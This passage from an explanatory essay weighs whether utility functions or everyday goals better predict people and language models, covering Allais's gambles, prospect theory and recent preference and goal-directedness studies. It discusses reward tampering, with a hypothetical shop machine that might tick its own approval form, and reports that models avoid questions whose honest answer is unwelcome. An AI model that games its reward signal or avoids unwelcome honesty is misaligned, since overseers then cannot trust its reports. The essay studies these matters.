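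Ngo said his complaint was different. He thought utility functions in general were the wrong tool for reasoning about advanced AI, just as health points are the wrong tool for reasoning about livers. He added that researchers in symbolic AI, who tried to build intelligent machines out of explicit symbols and rules, had spent an era trying to translate a mind's concepts into mathematics and had failed badly. He called this a loose comparison, meant to encourage Shimi to explain what they had done wrong. Shimi's first thought was that such a translation might be easier for someone who only wants to understand behaviour than for someone who wants to build a more capable machine.

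The analogy between livers and AI systems is weaker because developers train AI systems by scoring their results, whereas nobody can grow a liver by rewarding tissue for each health point. Developers therefore use the score to shape the system as well as to judge it. But a developer who knows the score may not know what the system has come to want, just as we couldn't work out how a liver works from knowing that evolution favoured animals that survived.

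### Honour and paths through time

In September 2021, Ngo asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what a person's utility function assigns its numbers to. Yudkowsky answered that the best way to grasp his concept would be to do a few dozen exercises. In each one, someone would show Ngo an agent whose choices supposedly couldn't fit expected utility, and Ngo would work out how to pump money from it or how to offer it money that it would pass up.

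According to Yudkowsky, an agent uses something like expected utility whenever it gives different weights to possible courses of events and uses those weights to decide how much to prepare for each. It doesn't need to use numbers or think about consequences in words. If Mara phones customers who are fairly likely to come but not those who almost certainly won't, he would see the pattern of our calculation in what she does, even if she has never heard of utility.

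Ngo asked about an agent whose sense of honour makes it turn down money. Yudkowsky saw two possibilities. Either an observer could see honour as a way of steering towards some outcome, or honour was something that selection for other outcomes wouldn't have produced. Ngo objected that people often don't see their principles as a way of getting anywhere. Someone with an instinct against killing may just think that killing is wrong, yet evolution gave people such instincts. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that people don't understand their own minds very well. A shepherd can count sheep correctly without knowing why 2 + 2 = 4. (He also doubted that an instinct against killing is universal.)

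This makes the theory very hard to refute with examples of principled behaviour, because if we can find some result that honour serves, honour counts as steering towards that result. But finding such a result only shows what honour was good for, perhaps in the distant past. Someone who has to deal with a person with a sense of honour would also want to know whether she would give it up if it no longer served that purpose.

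### What counts as a successful prediction

Ngo then asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for expected utility theory. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped human beings to run around the savannah, yet they had gone to the moon. He thought Ngo was viewing utility far too narrowly if he associated it with economics.

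Ngo wanted examples of successful predictions people had made using the theory. Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because people had usually made the same predictions earlier for shallower reasons. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone knew that already, but the theory explains why organisms want things connected with reproduction rather than, for example, wanting to roll down hills. Similarly, Yudkowsky said, expected utility theory predicts that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. It also predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, he will look for another.

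He predicted that if developers train a large network until it can solve many new kinds of problem, the network will tend to weight the outcomes it values and the paths that might lead to them. It would then roughly multiply these weights to divide its limited resources between competing plans.

Ngo replied that any theory can have implications we can't check yet. He thought that a theory with such strong implications for future AI should also yield new claims about things we can check now. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they already know, and the best protection he knew of was to make predictions that could turn out to be false. Yudkowsky answered that we have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings. We have to reason from them as well as we can, because anyone who refuses will end up relying on some other theory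 without admitting it. He said he would be much more confident if experiments had confirmed detailed predictions from the theory. Ngo thought that having only two examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

Another weakness of Yudkowsky's examples is that they support what utility theory and folk psychology have in common, so they can't show what utility theory adds. Anyone who explains people by their beliefs and desires already expects them to want some things more than others and to look for a way around a regulation. Multiplying the weights, however, does go beyond common sense, as we saw with the price of the call.

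Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to discussing that kind of example. Ngo had said that probability theory led to successful new predictions, citing applications of the central limit theorem, which concerns the averages of many random events. Yudkowsky asked whether he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for his theory, including optimal stopping algorithms, which calculate when to stop searching or waiting and act. He thought this would be too easy and would have little bearing on whether such calculations happen inside an advanced AI. Ngo called these examples better than nothing, but thought they depended on shallower features of the theory. The phone call is a similar kind of problem. Our calculation shows that Mara would do well to follow the rule if the numbers are right, but it doesn't show that she or any AI system follows it.

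In a comment on the published discussion, a reader asked whether the successes of reinforcement learning should count, since it is roughly an engineer's version of expected utility theory. Ngo found the example helpful but said he would have to think much more about it.

### Prices inside a bacterium

John Wentworth offered a prediction that Ngo liked better. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids, fats and other substances, and it can often turn one substance into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any time we can assign each substance a value such that the bacterium suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces.

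Suppose it takes one unit of energy to turn substance A into substance B, and another to turn B back into A. Let a, b and e be the values of A, B and a unit of energy. The bacterium should run the first reaction only if a + e ≤ b, and the second only if b + e ≤ a. Adding the two inequalities gives 2e ≤ 0, which is impossible if energy has any value. So the bacterium shouldn't run both reactions at once, because it would burn energy and end up where it started, like the professor who kept paying the dean.

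That is obvious without utility theory, but the prediction also covers whole networks of reactions, where a wasteful loop would be hard to spot. Wentworth extended it to stored resources such as fat. The value of an organism's unused fat should be a weighted sum of its values in the environments the organism might soon be in, and the weights should be consistent across resources.

Wentworth knew of no experiments that had tested this. He also expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. Shimi worried that these exceptions would make the theory impossible to disprove. Wentworth answered that they led to a second prediction, that wherever a cell seems to waste resources, biologists should find that it gets something useful in return. If they looked and found nothing, he said, that would count heavily against the theory. Ngo thought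 that collecting more such examples was among the most promising ways to bring the two sides together.

If Wentworth is right, utility theory can help explain things like a bacterium's chemistry, where folk psychology has very little to offer. But his values describe how a cell trades one resource for another, which makes them more like exchange rates than desires. A biologist could use them without supposing that the cell has goals.

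### Calculus and turbulent economies

Yudkowsky later suggested that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. He thought probability theory and expected utility were more like calculus than like Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to predict that Neptune existed. It would have made sense to ask Newton how he knew that the planets move as his equations describe, but not to ask him to prove that calculus is powerful by producing some valuable object with it. So Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask how we know that real agents come close to the abstract description.

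Ngo replied that we first need to know whether the description has a definite meaning outside a few artificial cases. He gave the example of saying that fluid dynamics applies to the economy, since money flows and markets can be turbulent. This would be a suggestive metaphor from which we couldn't derive much. He admitted that the comparison exaggerated his view, because he did think Yudkowsky's idea contained something very important. He asked for new predictions to help him tell a precise idea from a metaphor, since he couldn't see the idea as Yudkowsky did.

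Each standard is reasonable for a different kind of claim. If serving the customer is worth 10, staying costs 4 and there is a 30% chance that he will come, then the call is worth 1.8. This follows by arithmetic and needs no experiment, and in this respect utility theory is like calculus. The claim that highly capable AI systems will weigh their options in this way is about the world, so it needs evidence, much as a claim about the planets does.

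### Obedience or signs of approval

Even if Yudkowsky's prediction is right, it doesn't tell us what such systems will value, which was Ngo's main concern in his exchange with Demski. Ngo wanted to know whether an advanced AI would really want to obey people, or would want something like a universe full of tiny humans saying "good job". Demski answered that utility theory would again add formality, which he thought was pretty useful.

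Suppose Mara buys a machine to work in her shop overnight. Each morning she ticks a form if it has done what she wanted. The machine might want to do what she wants, or it might only want ticks. It thinks there is a 30% chance that she wants the shelves rearranged. Success would raise its utility by 10, and the work would lower it by 4. As with the phone call, asking her first is worth 1.8 to the machine. This is true whichever of the two it wants, so Mara can't tell which kind of machine she has bought from the fact that it asks.

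If the two machines had a chance to tick the form themselves, only the one that wants ticks would have a reason to do it. Once we know what each machine values, we can use utility theory to work out how much it would give up or risk for that chance. But both sets of preferences obey the axioms, so we can't use them to predict which machine the developers will produce.

Demski's simplicity prior might favour one of them. A tick is easy to describe as a mark on a form, while "what Mara wants" involves her intentions. But if a machine already has a concept of what people want, a goal that uses it may be just as short to describe. Which goal is simpler therefore depends on the machine's concepts, and Ngo thought concepts were among the things people neglected when they talked about utilities.

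Folk psychology includes many expectations about what people want, drawn from long experience of people. Mara would be astonished if her human assistant started ticking his own forms, but she has no such experience of the machine. If its developers trained it only in shops where it couldn't reach the form, and the owners ticked the form whenever, and only when, it had done what they wanted, then everything it did in training fits both descriptions.

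## How well each account predicts people and AI systems

Whether people and machines behave as either description predicts is a question for experiments. The forum essay *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists four claims that people often run together when they argue about it:

- Utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences, even though people in some experiments hardly seem to pursue goals at all.
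- The first AI system with general abilities like a person's will behave as if it were maximising some utility function.
- As AI systems go well beyond human abilities, they will behave more and more in this way.
- For any given person, there is a utility function that her values would approach if she had enough time and resources to reflect.

Someone can accept the third claim and doubt the second. If the pressure to avoid money pumps grows with ability, the first general systems might fit the axioms about as well as people do, and later ones might fit them better. Nobody can test the fourth claim yet, because that would require giving a person unlimited time to think.

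Rohin Shah used the example of a twitching robot to show that any behaviour fits some utility function. An experiment can therefore count against utility functions only if it limits what those functions may depend on. Most of the experiments below do this by fixing the outcomes in advance as sums of money, sentences about the world, or tasks to perform.

### Two choices that Allais offered

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles with very large prizes, in francs:

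| Choice | Option | 500 million | 100 million | Nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and then D. Suppose they are maximising expected utility, and set the utility of winning nothing at 0. If they prefer A to B, then

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500).

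If they prefer D to C, then 0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100), which reverses the first inequality. No utilities for the three prizes can satisfy both inequalities, however cautious the person is. This pattern breaks the independence axiom, as Mara's preferences about the holiday draw do.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version with smaller, imaginary prizes to 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In the first choice, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Since 61% made both of these choices, the inconsistency is within individuals and doesn't come from averaging across people.

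We could make utility theory fit the common choices by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". That is reasonable if people would deeply regret the gamble, but we know about such regret from folk psychology, not from the axioms. Folk psychology doesn't predict much better, though. If we know only that someone wants money and wants to avoid regret, we can explain any of the four combinations of choices, but only after seeing it. The policy "take a sure thing if there is one, and otherwise go for the bigger prize" predicts both common choices, but it also predicts that people will take a certain penny over a 99% chance of a fortune.

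### Giving weights to probabilities

Kahneman and Tversky's own theory changes expected utility in two main ways. People value gains and losses from some reference point, usually what they have now, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. They also multiply these values by decision weights, which differ from the probabilities. In a revised version from 1992, the weight on a probability p of a gain is

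w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the typical participant in their study had a γ of about 0.61. The weight on certainty is 1, but the weight on 99% is only 0.912, so losing the last percentage point reduces it by almost 0.09. Going from 34% to 33% reduces the weight by only 0.005, from 0.339 to 0.334.

This explains the choices with smaller prizes, where the theory picks the popular option both times. On their estimates, 2,500 is worth about 1.037 times as much as 2,400. If we give 2,400 a value of 1, the certain prize scores 1. The gamble scores 0.924, which is the sum of 0.912 for its 99% chance of at least 2,400 and 0.334 × 0.037 = 0.012 for its 33% chance of the extra hundred. In the second choice, the 33% chance of 2,500 scores 0.346 and the 34% chance of 2,400 scores 0.339.

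With Allais's original prizes, the same estimates favour B over A. They are based on much smaller sums, where twice the money is worth nearly twice as much, but few people value hundreds of millions that way. So even the better theory needs new estimates when the stakes change. It still multiplies values by weights, so its success favours a modified utility theory over a plain list of goals.

One commenter on the forum essay thought that prospect theory does better than expected utility in experiments, but not well enough to be a basis for AI systems that serve people. Another replied that such systems need some systematic account of human mistakes. As an example, he said that he loves his children and likes chocolate. At a given moment he is much more likely to want a break from his children than from chocolate, but he would want an AI system to give more weight to his children.

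People choose more consistently when no risk is involved. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research and reports that people sometimes make circular choices, mostly between options of nearly equal value. Once researchers allow for some randomness in people's answers, serious cycles are rare. A ranking of outcomes therefore describes people fairly well, apart from the sacred values they refuse to trade, while expected utility over money describes their gambles less well.

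### Working backwards from a path

We have treated the folk account as leaving out numbers, but some psychologists think people use rough utilities, without noticing, whenever they work out what someone else wants.

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed small groups of adults an animation of a figure moving through a simple maze with three possible goals and sometimes an obstacle. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely it was that the figure was heading for each goal. In another experiment, participants judged which goal the figure had been pursuing earlier.

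The researchers compared these ratings with a model in which the figure plans its route. Each step has a cost, and the figure usually, but not always, takes the step that leaves the lowest total cost to its goal. The model then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the steps. Suppose Mara's assistant reaches a junction on his bicycle and could be going to the hospital or the library. Turning left would leave him four streets from the hospital and six from the library, and turning right would leave him six from the hospital and four from the library. If each street costs 1 and the chance of a turn is proportional to e raised to minus the remaining cost, he turns left 88% of the time when he wants the hospital and 12% of the time when he wants the library. If we start with even odds and see him turn left, we should be 88% confident that he wants the hospital. A second left turn at a junction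 with the same distances should make us 98% confident.

In each experiment, the best version of the model correlated above 0.9 with people's average ratings. A rule of thumb based only on the latest movement did worse. No single version was best in every experiment, because observers sometimes allowed for a change of goal and sometimes for a stop on the way.

Julian Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2016) broadened the idea in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, which reviews experiments with adults and children. They propose that people understand each other by assuming that everyone maximizes reward minus cost. If Mara walks past a nearby café to one ten minutes further on, her friends infer that she likes the second café enough to make up for the walk. If she stops at the nearer one, they learn much less about which she prefers.

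Children seem to reason this way very early. In one of the studies behind the proposal, toddlers saw two puppets operate a toy, one easily and the other with difficulty. When both puppets later refused to help someone with the toy, the children judged the less competent one nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it. In a related 2017 study, Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old infants a character that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one of them. The infants expected it to prefer the goal it had worked harder for.

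These results make the two accounts look less like rivals, and they support something like David Lewis's view that decision theory is the core of common sense. Mara's friends may already have a rough idea of how much she wants to serve the man and how much she would mind being late, though they can't state it as a number.

But the experiments test what observers infer, and the people they observe may not be maximising anything. An observer who assumed that everyone maximises expected winnings would be wrong about the choices people make in Allais's problems. The tasks also had a few visible goals and obvious costs, so they don't show that people use rough utilities to understand someone who keeps a rule or wishes she cared less about ratings.

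### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

For AI systems, most of the evidence comes from large language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 of them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first or second.

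There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some of them, choosing pairs that would be most informative. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers. In their method the utility of an outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

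where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For example, if two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0.4 and each has a variance of 0.18, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. If the fitted utilities also predict answers that the researchers held back, the model's choices roughly follow a single ranking.

More capable models did better on nearly every measure. The fitted utilities predicted more of their answers. A model that answered at random would form a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The utility they gave a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

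This result is the strongest evidence here that utility functions fit AI systems and can be expected to fit later ones better. A plain list of goals would not have predicted so many answers about kayaks, elections and poverty. But the result covers only questionnaire answers, and when answering in their own words, even the largest models didn't always name their highest-ranked option.

Simple policies still explained some answers. When a model had no clear preference, it often picked "A" every time or "B" every time, whatever the two options were. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference. Treating such answers as a fifty-fifty split made the utilities fit better, which supports their interpretation, but the averaging hides the policy an observer would need to predict any single answer.

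### Changing the question

If a model has stable utilities, rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long passages of code. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated across these changes.

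Other researchers find that models' choices are less stable. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles that models endorse with the choices they make in particular situations. They also varied the wording of questions, such as a choice between two treatment programmes described by how many people each would save. Small changes to a question often reversed a model's choice. Some changes added context that could justify a different choice, so not every reversal is an inconsistency.

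Ford and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the sizes of preferences must agree as well as their order. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of what a customer wanted and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose two tickets each cost $300, and a model answers that the customer would pay at most $400 for the first flight and $460 for the second. When asked how much the second ticket's price could rise before the customer stopped preferring it, the model should answer $60. If its average answer is $35, no single dollar value for each flight can fit all three answers.

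They asked each question 15 times to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons. The methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six comparisons. Even with the best possible values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

These models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results don't show what the models themselves prefer. They are evidence against treating such estimates as exact utilities. The estimates mostly support only a rough ranking, which we could also get from an ordinary description of the customer's goals. Ford and colleagues note that people are inconsistent about prices too, and that nobody has yet given people the same test to see whether the models are less consistent.

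### Choosing work and then doing it

A model can say it prefers something without having to act on that preference, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, and the gap was larger in more capable models.

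In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly favoured questions designed to draw out the mostly contemplative kind of text they write when free to choose their own topic. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a question rated high for unwelcome honesty would be chosen over one rated low only about 14% of the time.

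The folk vocabulary describes these results well. "It dislikes tedious work" covers sorting, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals, and leads us to expect similar choices about other dull tasks. Wang and colleagues use such words only for tendencies to choose, and take no position on whether models feel anything. They needed fitted scores to measure the strength of each tendency, so the experiment favours goals that come in degrees over a bare list of goals or a separate utility for every task.

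More capable models also made fewer circular choices between questions; the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. But several weaker models strongly tended to pick the option in a particular position, which alone produces cycles. Without those models, the correlation for questions was −0.60, and a weaker measure based on rank order was no longer statistically significant. For choices between professional tasks, such as work in real estate or health care, little trend remained. "Pick the first option" may therefore describe some weak models better than any set of preferences does, and part of the apparent growth in consistency may come from the loss of this tendency.

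Wang and colleagues reply that circular choices are inconsistent whatever causes them. That is true, but the cause matters for predicting the next choice. They also report that another 2026 study, by Yamin and colleagues, found only moderate consistency in models' choices.

### Offering a model what it prefers

If fitted utilities measure what a model wants, the model should work harder when good work would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering*, using outcomes such as new policies or lives saved in particular countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the answers held back from the fitting.

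They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that if the model's work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In half the cases it was one the model had ranked highly, and in the other half one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the work without seeing which outcome was on offer. The results show how often they preferred the first version in each comparison, leaving out ties:

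| Comparison | First version judged better |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a special effort against not told | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, since the result was indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The models were able to do better work, and did so when told to make an effort. The policy "try harder when the instructions say to" predicts the quality of their work better than utilities do, even though those utilities fit the models' choices almost perfectly.

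A defender of utility functions could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Someone who thinks a prize is imaginary has no reason to work for it, however much she would like it. But the models wrote worse when the stated outcome was harmful, so they didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. Training to avoid anything harmful might explain the worse writing even if the models had no belief about what the sponsor would do.

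The experiment is especially relevant to the mentalist reading of utility. Mazeika and colleagues had predicted a model's utilities from patterns in its internal activity, which suggests that the model represents them. Zhou and Ackerman show that the model may not act on them the way Mara acts on her wish for a good review when she stays in the shop after six.

### Measuring each block once

Another group of experiments gives a model a goal and asks how fully it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a group that includes Rohin Shah, define goal-directedness as a tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal. They measure it as

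(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks in a simulated world. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers also tested the model's measuring skill separately. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model's measuring skill would let it reach 17.5, and it reaches 16.5. Its score is its gain over random divided by the gain its skill would allow, or 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6.

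Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, but went ahead without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four kinds of task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait that varies between models.

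The plain description "it is trying to build the tallest tower" correctly predicts that a model will measure the blocks, compare them and stack two, but not how many measurements it will take. A utility function could include a penalty for each measurement, and information is less useful when it is less likely to change a choice, as with Mara's phone call. But most models didn't choose the best blocks, so already knowing the answer can't be why they stopped measuring. We would have to work out the penalty from the same behaviour we wanted to predict.

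*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) also found that goals predict a model's behaviour within limits. The model kept pursuing its goal when the researchers changed the surroundings without making the task harder, and it could handle goals that were steps towards other goals. It did worse when tasks were harder or when irrelevant features looked like goals. Its success in changed surroundings favours explaining its behaviour by an ordinary goal rather than a fixed list of movements, which would have failed there.

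### Consistent and random errors

If a capable AI system does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal steadily or pursuing nothing in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to separate these by giving a model the same problem many times. They split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

One measure of an AI system's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Bias is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other.

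Suppose a machine is meant to keep an insulin fridge at 5 degrees, but it sets the fridge to 6 half the time and 10 the other half. Its average setting is 8, so the bias is 3 and bias² is 9. Each setting is 2 degrees from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 9 + 4 = 13, and the incoherence is the variance's share of that, 4/13 or about 31%. A machine that always chose 8 would have an incoherence of zero, and its mistake would be easy to predict.

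Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this result. Harder problems need more reasoning, but when a model answered the same science question many times, its longer attempts were still more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

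In one family of models, larger versions made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers made the errors less random, but a machine that acts in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Neither a utility function, a goal nor a simple policy can predict random errors in detail, such as whether the fridge will be at 6 or 10 degrees tonight. But a system that makes random errors can still have a goal, just as a chess player who blunders unpredictably still wants to win. A system can also have the right goal and make consistent errors. The fridge machine might aim for 5 degrees but keep the fridge at 8 because its thermometer reads 3 degrees too low.

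The study weakens the case for expecting later systems to fit utility functions better. More capable models give more consistent answers when they only have to choose between two sentences, but the results on hard problems suggest that the randomness could return on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

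They make an exception for systems whose developers reward the wrong thing. They didn't test this, because their tasks had clear right answers. If training pushes a system closer to a mistaken target, its other errors may shrink while the error caused by the target remains. If the developers of Mara's overnight machine had scored it only by ticks on the form, a better-trained machine might make the same mistake every night.
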